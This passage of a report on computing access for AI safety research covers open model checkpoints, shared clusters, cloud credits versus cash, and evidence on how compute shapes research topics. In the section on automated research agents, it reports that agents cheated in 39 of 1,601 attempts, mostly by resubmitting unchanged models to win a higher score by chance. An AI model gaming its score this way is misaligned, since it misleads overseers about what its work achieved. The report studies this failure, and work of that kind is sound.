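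The checkpoints make it cheap to study when a model learns something. Running 8 million tokens through all 154 checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model takes around 13 H100-hours and costs about $35, while training that model once takes about 28,000 A100-hours by the usual rule of thumb. Biderman and colleagues used the checkpoints to test whether models are more likely to memorise text that appears late in training, and found that the order of the text made little difference.

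More than a thousand papers cite Pythia, and some groups have added to it. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained 45 more models, with nine new random seeds at each of five sizes. These provide the repeated runs that are too expensive for most pretraining studies, though the largest model has only 410 million parameters.

Pythia's models are now old and were not trained as assistants, so they are a poor choice for studying deception or long tasks. The closest successor is Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025 with its training data, code and checkpoints from each stage of training, including the reasoning stage. The smaller of its two main sizes has 7 billion parameters and was trained on almost 6 trillion tokens, which would take about 174,000 H100-hours by the rule. Few academic groups could pay for that much computing, but any of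 them can download the trained model.

Gemma Scope does something similar for interpretability. Google DeepMind released it in 2024 for its Gemma 2 models. It consists of hundreds of sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations into simpler parts. Each one approximates the activations for a token as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the model, b is a constant, and each d is a fixed direction from a dictionary with thousands of entries. Each f measures how strongly its direction is present. Training reduces the approximation error and penalises the number of nonzero f values, so only a few directions are active at a time. Ideally, each direction corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as French text or a mention of danger. Researchers can then see which directions are active when a model gives a certain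 answer, and change one to see whether the answer changes.

Google DeepMind used more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute to build Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders for Gemma 2 models. That much computing would take about 44,000 H100-hours and cost $121,000 at October's transaction price. The team also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, roughly 45,000 times the default storage for a user of the CAIS cluster. But a student can use the finished autoencoders for the smallest Gemma 2 model on a single desktop GPU. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

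Large models create a different problem, since a group may be unable to load them. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps open models running on shared machines. David Bau leads it at Northeastern University with $9 million from the US National Science Foundation. Users write an experiment on their own computer with a software library called NNsight, which sends instructions to the server. The server runs the model, reads or changes the requested activations, and returns only the values the user asked for. Many people can use the same copy of the model at once.

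One of the models NDIF has offered is Llama 3.1 405B. Its weights take up 810 GB at two bytes per parameter, more than a server with eight 80 GB GPUs can hold, but a researcher using NDIF needs only a laptop and an internet connection. This works well for studies that don't involve retraining the model, such as the function-vector experiment by Todd and colleagues, from Bau's group. Users are limited to the models NDIF chooses to host, and they can't retrain the shared copy.

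| Route | What researchers can study | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| API credits | Behaviour of the latest public models | Read activations or change pretraining |
| Downloaded weights | Internal computations; effects of fine-tuning | Examine the training text, unless the developer released it |
| Pythia or Olmo checkpoints | When a model learns something; effects of later training | Remove text the model has already learned from |
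| Gemma Scope | Which recognisable features are active inside Gemma | Apply the same autoencoders to unrelated models |
| NDIF | Internal computations of models too large to load locally | Retrain the shared model or inspect closed ones |

### How released models steer research

Because of these releases, some questions take far less compute to study than others. A Fellows team, for example, published a tool that traces the steps a model takes towards an answer. The tool needs components trained in advance for each model, and for Gemma 2 2B the team could adapt ones that Google DeepMind had released with Gemma Scope. A student who wants to try the method will naturally start with a supported model, because preparing another one could use most of the project's compute.

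When research groups work on the same few models, they can check and build on each other's results without wondering whether a disagreement comes from differences between the models. But they may spend years describing the peculiarities of one model.

A shared tool can lead researchers to choose a particular method as well as a particular model. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler classifier at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar settings, and the team made further work on them a lower priority. Anyone who had chosen the method mainly because Gemma Scope's autoencoders were free had reason to reconsider. Autoencoders may still be useful for exploring what a model has learned, since a classifier finds only what the researcher already knows to look for.

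Convenience affects researchers inside AI companies too. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), all of the company's Fellows projects use open-weight models. The fellows in that study chose two small Qwen models partly because experiments on them were fast. They looked for ways to train a strong model using a weak one as its teacher, and their best method almost matched training on correct answers. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4, it produced no statistically significant improvement. This shows that a very strong result on a convenient model may not help with a commercial one, though a test of one idea with a simple scoring method can't establish that results from small models generally fail to transfer.

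A later Anthropic study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), had more success, at least among open models. The researchers developed methods on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They studied deception in Gemma 2 2B, which was then two years old. Their training runs had to finish in about half an hour on one GPU, which ruled out most newer and more capable models.

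Developers have some influence over research they don't fund, because they choose what to release. Most release a model's weights without its training text, so outsiders can readily study what the model does and how, but seldom which documents it learned this from. Research on training data is therefore concentrated on a few fully open model families, such as Pythia and Olmo.

### What credits buy when AI agents do the research

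In the studies described so far, people designed the experiments and used AI models as subjects or tools. Researchers can now also spend API credits on agents that do much of the research. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) released an agent that fine-tunes models to correct safety failures. The August study by Chen and colleagues tested whether agents could find new training methods to correct ten failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and agreement with a user's mistaken beliefs.

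For each failure, AI agents first reviewed the existing literature. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results, and submitted its code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on an H200. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see it before choosing what to try next. They weren't allowed to use test questions as training data or make the small model imitate a stronger one.

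The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model's score rose from 0.4 to 0.7, the fraction was 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five tests. Because this mean involves multiplying the fractions together, a method that brought no improvement on one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

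An agent used about $4 of API time per hour, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, so a $1,000 credit award could pay for one attempt on one failure, with little left over. The GPUs cost extra. Training roughly 150 methods at half an hour each would take about 75 GPU-hours, plus time for testing. At the same hourly rate, the agents alone would have cost about $8,000 in a larger experiment, in which 12 agents worked for a week on a 72-billion-parameter model. In the earlier study with the Qwen models, Anthropic spent $18,000 on 800 agent-hours, including training, or about $22 per hour.

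The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures, and the improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen. On the seven failures for which human researchers submitted ideas, the best agent method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours. The 28 researchers had at least a year's experience in technical safety research and could spend up to eight hours developing an idea. Giving new agents a human idea as a starting point didn't improve their results.

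The contest favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could learn from every attempt, while the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. Picking the best of about 150 noisy scores also favours the agents. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, compared with an average of 20 percent for six human proposals, but that compares the agents' best methods with typical human ones. Claude's method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. Anthropic also sells the model that did the work, so an outside replication would be valuable, and the public code makes one feasible.

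The monitors found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. A group that replaces a researcher with agents still has to check the agents' work, and the $4 an hour doesn't include the cost of checking.

If these results hold up, a small grant of credits would support much more research than it did when it paid only for answers to test questions. The gain would be largest for problems that already have a good automatic test, because the agents had nothing to improve against when a failure was too new or rare for anyone to have built one. They also tended to choose similar methods. When they worked on models' tendency to agree with mistaken users, 98 percent of their proposals relied on one published technique. If many groups spend their credits on the same agent, safety research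 could produce far more results on measurable problems without exploring many more ideas.

Agents don't remove the need for GPUs either. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each takes half an hour to train, but Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only in work that lasts for days. Testing a fix for those may require many long runs. Some experiments also need unfinished models that outside groups can't obtain, even if they can pay for the agent. For example, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the improved version had closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the released model.

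## Shared cluster, cloud credits or cash

A funder with a few million dollars to spend on computing for safety researchers can build or rent one central cluster, as CAIS did. It can also pay universities to buy their own machines, hand out cloud credits, or give each group cash to spend on GPUs, salaries or anything else. The choice affects how many GPU-hours researchers get for the money and who decides how to use them.

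### Sharing GPUs between groups

Suppose ten groups each need 64 GPUs for a tenth of the time. If every group buys its own, they need 640 GPUs between them, and on average 576 of those are idle. If they share a pool of 128, two groups can work at once, and the pool falls short only when three or more want their GPUs at the same time. If the groups' needs are independent, the chance that exactly k of them want GPUs at a given moment is:

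P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10−k)

C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k groups out of ten. The formula gives 34.9 percent for no groups, 38.7 percent for one and 19.4 percent for two, so a fifth of the hardware is enough 93 percent of the time. If the scheduler picks at random who waits during a shortage, a group that wants its GPUs has to wait about 8.5 percent of the time.

The result depends heavily on the groups' needs being independent. If a shared conference deadline raises each group's chance of wanting GPUs to one half, the chance of a shortage rises to about 95 percent. The groups then want 320 GPUs on average, 2.5 times as many as the pool has, so the queue keeps growing until the deadline passes.

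| GPUs in the pool | Groups served at once | Chance of a shortage in a normal week | Chance of a shortage before a deadline |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 128 | 2 | 7.0% | 94.5% |
| 192 | 3 | 1.3% | 82.8% |
| 256 | 4 | 0.2% | 62.3% |
| 448 | 7 | almost none | 5.5% |

A pool needs 448 GPUs to be about as reliable before a deadline as a pool of 128 is in a normal week. That is still 30 percent fewer than 640, but most of them would be idle for the rest of the year. Real groups are more flexible than this calculation assumes, since they can start early or run on 32 GPUs for twice as long.

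The users of a cluster that serves only AI safety groups submit papers to the same few conferences, so their demand peaks at the same time. Chemists and biologists have different deadlines, so sharing the cluster with them makes demand steadier. But safety groups then have to compete with them for computing time, as they do on Isambard-AI.

Scheduling rules can decide who waits during a shortage, but they can't prevent one. Staff at Aalto University's cluster in Finland halve the weight of past use every 14 days, according to Aalto Scientific Computing's *The dilemma of setting Slurm parameters*. A group that used the cluster less for a month therefore moves up the queue, but only by passing other groups. On Empire AI's Alpha cluster, which ten institutions share, the scheduler ranks fairness between institutions above the order in which jobs were submitted, according to Arias's *The Empire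 AI Alpha Fairshare and Performance Model*.

### Renting by the hour

A cloud company also runs a pool, and most of its customers don't have conference deadlines. A group that reserves GPUs for a year pays for the idle hours, while a group that rents by the hour doesn't. Reserving is cheaper if:

u > r / h

Here u is the share of time the GPUs are in use, r is the hourly price on a one-year contract and h is the hourly price on demand. With 2026 prices of $2.35 and $4.50 for an H100, the break-even point is 52 percent use. The ten groups' pool of 128 GPUs would be in use about half the time, so reserving it would cost roughly the same as renting by the hour. A single group that reserved its own 64 GPUs and used them a tenth of the time would pay five times as much as if it rented by the hour.

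This comparison assumes that the group can rent 64 GPUs by the hour, with fast links between them. GPUs working on the same training run exchange results constantly, so slow links leave them idle. SF Compute's *Bay Bridge*, an undated sales page, claims that other providers require at least a year's contract for 1,024 linked H100s, at about $25 million, while SF Compute would rent them for one month for about $2.5 million. SF Compute has an interest in making this comparison, and the prices may be out of date. But a provider's hourly price is of little use to a group that needs GPUs for a month if the provider requires a year's contract. Cloud customers' needs can also rise at the same time, and on-demand GPUs sold out in early 2026.

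Universities that run their own clusters rarely think the cloud would save them money. In a survey by the Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation, which represents such centres, no respondent had found the commercial cloud financially better than its existing methods. The respondents had reason to defend their own machines, but the formula does favour owning or reserving for a busy shared cluster.

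Another weakness of cloud credits is that the group has to pay the provider's price. At Amazon's on-demand rate, $100,000 of credit buys about 14,500 H100-hours, while $100,000 in cash buys about 36,500 at October's transaction price. Credits are still a good deal for researchers when the cloud company donates them, and the donation costs the company less than its face value. A charity that bought the same credits at full price would waste much of its money.

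### Harvard's Kempner cluster

Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, runs one of the largest academic AI clusters in the world. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan founded the institute with a $500 million donation (Martinez and Mezitis, 2023, *Harvard’s Kempner Institute Expands Academic Computing Cluster, Adds Nearly 400 GPUs*). The cluster opened with 144 A100s and added 384 H100s in 2023. An expansion announced in March 2026 brought the total to 1,144 GPUs, including 424 H200s, according to the institute's *Kempner AI Cluster*.

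It isn't a safety cluster, but its rules include an unusually explicit case for pooling, because the institute wants professors to put money into its annual purchase instead of buying GPUs themselves. In its governance guidelines, the Kempner Institute (2023) offers them five advantages:

- The institute buys in bulk and pays less per GPU.
- A professor can pay for a fraction of a GPU. Money that would buy four GPUs separately might buy a share equal to 4.5.
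- The institute installs and maintains the hardware.
- Contributors can sometimes use more than their share, and they can keep working when some of the machines fail.
- Software engineers who know the cluster help contributors with their code.

A professor who pays for 5 percent of a purchase gets a larger fair share in the queue, equal to 5 percent of the new hardware's computing power, for about five years. But contributors get no priority over other users, and those who leave Harvard get nothing back. A lab that needs GPUs on a particular date might reasonably prefer to buy its own.

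Large buyers can also get hardware sooner. The University of Utah's computing centre received discounted servers in under two months instead of the usual six, according to the university's SCI Institute. The university had a partnership with NVIDIA, and the servers became available because an earlier order had fallen through. A single laboratory is unlikely to get such an offer.

Some evidence suggests that support staff are worth paying for. *Application of the cyberinfrastructure production function model to R1 institutions*, a study of leading American research universities, found positive returns from spending on both computing and the people who run it, although the pattern varied between institutions. Such evidence can't fully separate cause from effect, because universities that win more grants can also afford more computers and staff.

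The Kempner Institute's *Cluster Usage Policies* limit each user to 16 GPUs at once, each lab to 96, and each job to two days. At 16 GPUs, a pretraining run of 20,000 GPU-hours would take 52 days. Users can exceed the caps in a separate queue, where the scheduler may interrupt their jobs, or they can ask a committee to reserve GPUs for them.

Elise Porter, the Kempner Institute's executive director, says most institutions would have to stop all other work for months to run one large project. John (2026), in *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard*, reports that the expanded cluster can give a single project nearly 400 H200s while everyone else uses the remaining GPUs. The same pretraining run would then take about two days. Only a very large cluster can do this, which is an argument for one big pool over several medium-sized ones.

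The Kempner Institute alone decides who can use its cluster. Even members of a Kempner lab must request permission before they can run jobs, according to FASRC, the Harvard computing service that hosts the cluster. Since 2025 the institute has also offered Accelerator Awards to other Harvard professors, with up to 64 GPUs for up to 30 days, or about 46,000 GPU-hours. The largest award is worth $126,000 at October's transaction price for H100s and is enough for two pretraining runs. It falls in the range of 15,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours that Britain's public calls for applications don't cover.

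The award comes with no cash. Applicants must hold a faculty post, show that their code already works on a quarter of the GPUs they want, and propose a specific project rather than an exploratory one. These conditions prevent waste, since a team that spends two of its four weeks fixing software loses half its award. They also exclude researchers who don't yet know whether their idea works.

The institute made two awards in January 2026 and four in July. Five of the six are for biology, including two to the same laboratory for a model of virus evolution. The sixth is for Nada Amin's system for writing software and proving it correct, which could help make AI safer, according to *Kempner Institute Announces 2026 Accelerator Award Recipients* (Lang, 2026). The July projects run until March 2027, so it is too early to judge them. Six awards of the maximum size would use less than 3 percent of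 the expanded cluster's annual capacity.

The Kempner Institute has not published how busy its GPUs are, but it has a good way of reducing idle time. According to its *Access by FASRC Users*, anyone on Harvard's general research cluster can use idle Kempner GPUs, and the scheduler stops their jobs when a Kempner user needs the hardware. *O2 GPU Re-Queue Partition* describes the same arrangement at Harvard Medical School for GPUs that individual laboratories bought.

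A cluster can have a long queue while some of its reserved GPUs sit idle. Research Computing at the University of Virginia found significant delays for GPUs and introduced a policy against jobs that reserve GPUs without using them. Users who pay nothing for GPU time have little reason to release a GPU early.

**Ageing hardware.** The Kempner Institute expects its machines to last about five years, by which time new GPUs will be many times faster. University departments often keep old GPUs alongside new ones. In May 2026, University of Chicago Computer Science's *AI Cluster* listed 14 H100s and 92 A40s, an older and slower GPU, and some machines still had RTX 2080 Ti gaming cards from 2018. Old cards are fine for students and small experiments, but a group that needs 64 fast GPUs at once can't get them from such a cluster.

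### Hofvarpnir Studios

Hofvarpnir Studios, a small Californian nonprofit, is an example of a cluster provider with very little money. In March 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended a three-year grant of $1,443,540 for a cluster intended for Jacob Steinhardt's lab at the University of California, Berkeley, and researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research* (2022). Hofvarpnir later reported that dozens of independent researchers also used the machines.

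Hofvarpnir's hardware cost $1,185,481, or 82 percent of the grant, according to tax data compiled by Siviq. If Hofvarpnir paid about the price Khandelwal and colleagues found for an eight-GPU A100 machine, it could have bought six, or 48 GPUs in total. In 2024 it paid $70,142 to house the hardware in a data centre and nothing in salaries. Its three officers each reported working half an hour a week or less. This kept running costs very low, but users can't have had anything like the help that CAIS or Kempner staff give, unless volunteers provided it.

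Hofvarpnir took in about $1.62 million from 2021 to 2024, 89 percent of it from one grant. It earned $54,716 from services in 2023, according to Cause IQ's *Hofvarpnir Studios*, and received $66,500 in donations in 2024. At the end of 2024 it had $3,216 in cash, enough to house the machines for about two weeks. Hofvarpnir could keep the cluster running on small donations but couldn't afford to replace it.

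By then, the hardware had lost more than half its value on paper. This is a poor measure of how useful it still was, because the deductions match a standard American tax schedule that writes off 20 percent of the cost in the first year and 32 percent in the second. Hofvarpnir's filings describe its users but don't report how many GPU-hours they used, so the cost per hour is unknown.

In May 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a larger grant, of $2,587,634 over three years, directly to the university so that Steinhardt's lab could buy its own compute. At October 2026 transaction prices this would pay for about 36 H100s running continuously. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) gives no reason for bypassing Hofvarpnir. A lab that controls the money can rent newer GPUs when it needs them and doesn't depend on three part-time volunteers. But the new grant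 is for Steinhardt, his students and people affiliated with Berkeley, and doesn't mention the independent researchers. People without a lab can lose access to compute when a funder moves its money from a shared cluster to one lab.

### Compute or cash

Economists generally start by assuming that cash is at least as good for the recipient as an in-kind gift of the same value. A group given $100,000 in cash can spend it all on GPU time or hire someone, but a group given $100,000 worth of GPU time can't use it to hire. The restriction does no harm if the group would have bought that much compute anyway, but a group that is short of staff, as Geodesic was, would rather spend some of the money on salaries. Cash also gives groups a reason to avoid waste, since they can spend whatever they save on something else.

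The main reply to the case for cash is that a dollar can buy more compute when the funder spends it. Let c be the funder's cost for each GPU-hour that researchers use, and m the price the group would pay on the market. Giving compute is better than giving cash if the group values a dollar's worth of GPU time, at market prices, at more than c/m dollars in cash.

Isambard-AI costs $1.40 to $1.70 for each GPU-hour it can provide. At the middle of that range, with the machine busy 80 percent of the time, each hour used costs $1.94. The market price is $2.74, so the ratio of cost to market price (c/m) is 0.71. A group that values a dollar's worth of GPU time at 90 cents does better with machine time, while one that is short of staff and values it at 50 cents does better with cash. If the machine is busy only half the time, each hour used costs $3.10, which is more than the market price, so buying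 in bulk no longer saves money.

The need for support staff strengthens the case for providing compute in kind. A small group may need an engineer for only a few weeks a year, which is too short a time to hire one easily. A central team can share one engineer among ten groups, just as the groups can share 128 GPUs. Universities also usually deduct overheads from cash grants, and they have less opportunity to do so when the grant is time on someone else's machine.

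Some providers have no cash to offer. The AI Security Institute had a share of a machine that the government had already paid for, and it couldn't turn unused hours into salaries for Geodesic. Its award displaced whatever another research group would have done with the GPUs. A charity that hasn't yet spent its money should take the case for cash more seriously.

Someone still has to decide who gets cash. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, makes research grants from $12 million that Open Philanthropy gave it. It says in *Grantmaking* that it can consider only researchers nominated by established experts, because it lacks the staff to assess more people. An unknown researcher with a good idea may find it easier to get cluster access than one of these grants.

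A funder that offers groups a choice, as Schmidt Sciences did in 2026, doesn't have to guess what each one needs. The choice works best when the funder prices machine time at its actual cost, because otherwise groups will take free GPU-hours they hardly value.

### Foresight Institute's call for local machines

Some funders want researchers to own their hardware. In 2026 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds science and AI safety projects, invited proposals for small clusters that people could set up and run themselves, even at home. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* gives two main reasons. Researchers who rent computers may expose their data, and rents are rising, so they could later be priced out or cut off.

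The security argument is strongest for work with sensitive material, such as tests of whether a model can help with a cyberattack. A group with its own machine doesn't have to trust a cloud company with its data. But it has to secure the machine, and a three-person team may well be worse at this than a company with a full-time security department. Foresight asks for designs that don't require expert knowledge to secure, which would help if they can be built.

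Whether owning chips saves money over renting them depends on when a group buys. Owning protects a group from rent increases like those of 2026, but rents had fallen for a long time before that, and a group that bought before the fall would have missed the savings. Owners also keep the same chips as faster ones appear.

Grants typically range from $30,000 to $100,000. At the price Khandelwal and colleagues found, $100,000 would buy about half of an eight-GPU A100 machine, or roughly the four GPUs that a typical academic already has. This could make a real difference to an independent researcher who has none. It wouldn't help someone who needs 64 at once unless many owners connected their machines, but ordinary internet connections are far too slow for most large training runs.

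Like the ten groups with their own GPUs, small owners will often have idle machines. Foresight suggests selling the spare time through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, or joining a larger community cluster. Both would bring back some of the benefits of pooling, but letting strangers send work to the machine gives up part of the security that justified buying it.

Applications closed on 31 October 2026, and Foresight expects to review them in about three months, so it should announce the first awards around the end of January 2027. It mainly wants prototypes and business plans that other people can copy, so the results will be better evidence of whether local clusters are practical than of what safety researchers do with them.

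### Matching the arrangement to the work

For short tests, quick access matters more than the price of a GPU-hour. Fine-tuning a small model costs a few hundred dollars at most, and a month's wait for an award would cost the group more than that in salaries. Cash and small amounts of cloud credit work well for these tests. Idle time on a university cluster does too, because little work is lost if the scheduler interrupts an hour-long job.

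Long training runs need a reserved block of linked GPUs and someone who knows how to keep the GPUs running. A large shared machine is usually the best place for these runs, if it has enough GPUs for everyone or its operators are willing to make other users wait. The group also needs money for its own staff, so machine time alone may not be enough. If several groups plan to repeat their runs, it makes sense for the funder to schedule them one after another, away from conference deadlines, instead of leaving the groups to compete in a queue. Renting is a reasonable alternative for a single run if the group can find enough linked GPUs for a few days.

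Large awards of any kind are hardest for newcomers to get. FAR.AI asks for a nomination, the Kempner Institute asks for a faculty post and tested code, and CAIS gave weight to past research. A small allocation with few conditions suits newcomers best, because the provider loses little if the project fails and the newcomer gets results to show the next funder. Kempner tells applicants without a cluster to test their code on Harvard's idle GPUs before they apply, and Gateway gives university employees in Britain a similar start. Independent researchers can't use either, so a few thousand dollars in cash or credits may be their only way to build a record.

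## Evidence that access to computing changes research topics

Groups with free GPU time tend to run bigger experiments than groups without it, sometimes on different questions, but the GPU time may not be the cause. Providers don't choose groups at random, and many favour applicants who have a research record or have used GPUs before. Successful applicants are therefore likely to be more skilled, better known and more interested in large experiments than unsuccessful ones, even before they receive anything. Most of the evidence on compute and research topics has this selection problem.

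An equation shows what goes wrong when someone simply compares the two groups:

E(Y₁ | won) − E(Y₀ | lost) = [E(Y₁ | won) − E(Y₀ | won)] + [E(Y₀ | won) − E(Y₀ | lost)]

The average difference in research topics between groups that win a compute award and applicants that lose combines the effect of the compute on the winners with the difference that would have existed anyway. Suppose 40 percent of winners pretrain models and only 10 percent of losers do. If 25 percent of winners would have pretrained models anyway, using GPUs from somewhere else, the award raised the share by 15 percentage points, not 30. Nobody can observe that 25 percent directly, because the winners did get the compute.

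Researchers therefore need a comparison group that approximates what the winners would have studied without the compute. One option is applicants who narrowly missed out, but a study would need many of them. If 13 percent of rejected groups did pretraining, the same share as among foundation model papers, and an award doubled that share, it would take about 145 groups on each side to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. The CAIS cluster had only 63 projects in its first nine months. The other option is a natural experiment, in which access changes for reasons unrelated to the plans of the researchers affected.

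The claim that compute changes topics also needs to be more precise. A researcher with more compute may switch questions, or keep the same question and use a different method. Compute may also bring in people who couldn't have done the research before and who have their own questions, which would change the field's topics without any individual switching.

### What machine learning papers show

Besiroglu and colleagues studied topics directly by counting words that suggest heavy computing, such as "GPU" and "large-scale", in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers from 2012 to 2021 in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. A 10 percent rise in these words went with a 1.73 percent fall in the share of papers that academics wrote without company co-authors. The fall was larger in natural language processing, at 2.43 percent, and in language modelling, at 2.76 percent. If the overall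 relationship held for a doubling of these words, an academic-only share of 80 percent would fall to about 70 percent.

The academic share of papers on a subject could fall without any academic changing topic. Suppose academics write 80 papers a year on a subject and companies write 20. If companies start writing 40 and academics still write 80, the academic share falls from 80 to 67 percent. Companies did expand in this direction, since compute-related words grew by 33 percent in their abstracts and by 17.8 percent in academic ones. Counting these words is a rough measure, because a paper about working without a GPU also contains the word "GPU". Besiroglu and colleagues suggest other reasons for the gap between companies and universities, including a shortage of engineers in universities and academics' wider range of interests.

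*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) comes closer to a natural experiment. In 2012 a neural network trained on GPUs won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, and deep learning suddenly became the leading method in AI. Few people had expected this, so universities and companies hadn't prepared for it. Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They used the conferences outside AI, which deep learning had affected much less, to estimate how many papers each kind of institution would have published at AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off.

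| Type of institution | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---:|
| Technology companies in the Fortune Global 500 | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

These changes are large, given that the technology companies averaged only 23 papers per computer science conference. But they are changes in who took part, and topics would change only if the universities that lost ground had been asking different questions. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the divergence only partly to compute. The rise of deep learning also made skilled people and large datasets more valuable, and the top universities gained nearly as much as the companies without owning comparable data centres, which is hard to explain by compute alone.

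There has also been an enormous change of topic that happened without a matching change in the number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues found that foundation model papers grew from 2 percent of accepted papers at eight leading conferences in 2022 to 35 percent in 2024. Academics led most of this work, with 4,851 papers to the companies' 1,425. Yet the typical project still used between one and four GPUs. Academics moved into a subject known for its huge computing bills because companies had released models such as Llama and sold access to others such as GPT. (Faster GPUs presumably helped as well.)

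Something similar had happened on a smaller scale after Google released BERT, an early language model, in 2018. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the number of NeurIPS papers on BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3 percent of the conference's papers.

A shortage of GPUs therefore didn't keep academics away from large language models, but it may well have affected what they did with them. Few of the foundation model papers were about pretraining, the stage that uses the most GPUs. This fits the idea that compute influences the method more than the subject, although the same pattern would appear if most researchers found the other stages more interesting.

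### More papers and more citations

Compute could increase how much a group publishes, or how often others cite it, without changing what it studies. In an August 2026 study of language-processing papers, Chen and colleagues found a modest link between compute and citations. They measured each paper's GPU capability as the number of GPUs multiplied by their peak speed. Papers with ten times the capability ranked 3.52 percentile points higher in citations. If the link were causal, a group that moved from 8 GPUs to 80 could expect its average paper to rise from the 50th percentile to between the 53rd and 54th. Adding GPU capability to the statistical model explained only another 0.4 percent of the variation in citations.

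GPUs were also far more concentrated than citations. From 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers by GPU capability had 84 to 90 percent of each year's total capability but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. A paper in that top fifth had a 14.5 percent chance of being among the most-cited tenth, compared with 9.1 percent for other papers. Most of the highly cited papers came from outside the top fifth.

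Chen and colleagues compared papers with others on the same topic from the same year, so this result does not show whether compute affects which topics researchers choose. They also found that GPU capability differed between topics, with language-model agents and code models near the top and syntax and sentiment analysis near the bottom. If extra GPUs let a group switch from syntax to agents, and its citations rose because agents are popular, the comparison would leave out that gain.

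Hao and colleagues found that papers from groups with more computing had higher acceptance rates and more citations. The relationship was stronger when they measured total computing speed and not just the number of GPUs. They acknowledge that reputation and professional networks probably also affect these outcomes. A famous laboratory can get GPUs more easily, and reviewers and readers pay more attention to its papers.

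### The survey that put talent first

The main evidence against a strong effect of compute is CSET's survey, in which more researchers named talent than compute as the limit on their choice of projects. *Resource Democratization*, the peer-reviewed account of the survey, reports 410 complete and 123 partial responses from a list of about 31,000 researchers and engineers. Two thirds of those who finished worked in academia. Asked about their most significant project of the past five years, 90 percent rated specialised knowledge or skill as very or extremely important to its success, and 52 percent rated large amounts of compute that highly. If their budget doubled, 52 percent would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. Over the previous two years, 43 percent had never rejected a project because they lacked compute.

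However, 76 percent had revised a project at least sometimes because they didn't have enough compute. They reported revising projects for lack of compute about as often as for lack of researchers, but they rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of researchers. A revision might mean a smaller model, fewer comparisons or a different method. Based on these answers, compute often determines what form a project takes.

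A single comment in the survey also offers some support for the idea that researchers adapt to the computing they have before they notice a constraint. The respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and added that these areas held several lifetimes' worth of work. This choice of topic depended on compute, but researchers might well not mention such a choice if asked about projects they had rejected. The comment also suggests that the loss can be small if the remaining questions are just as good.

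Researchers who used the most compute were the most worried about having enough in future, and they more often changed their plans because they lacked it. One explanation in *Resource Democratization* is that people who like compute-heavy work choose it and then want more GPUs. If so, they would also be the keenest to apply for free compute, and large public programmes would probably change topics little because the computing time would go to people already doing that kind of research. CSET also warns that such programmes could widen existing inequalities.

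The survey is old for a fast-moving field. CSET sent it out mainly in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, when foundation models were still a small part of the literature. Far more researchers now work with large models, so the worried minority may have grown. GPU rental prices also rose sharply in 2026. And if AI agents can do part of a researcher's job for a few dollars an hour, as Anthropic's experiments suggest, a shortage of people becomes easier to fix, which makes compute a relatively tighter limit.

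However, the typical foundation model project still used only a few GPUs, and Geodesic was short of staff rather than compute in 2026. CSET's ranking of talent above compute may therefore still hold for most academics, but it is weak evidence about the small group who want to train large models.

### Mice, satellite images and game sensors

Economists have studied several cases in other sciences where a research tool suddenly became cheaper or easier to obtain. They usually compare how research changed where the new access mattered with how it changed where it didn't:

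effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

A is the affected group, B is the unaffected one, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after. Subtracting B's change removes the effect of anything that altered both groups, such as a general rise in publishing. This method, called difference-in-differences, works if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

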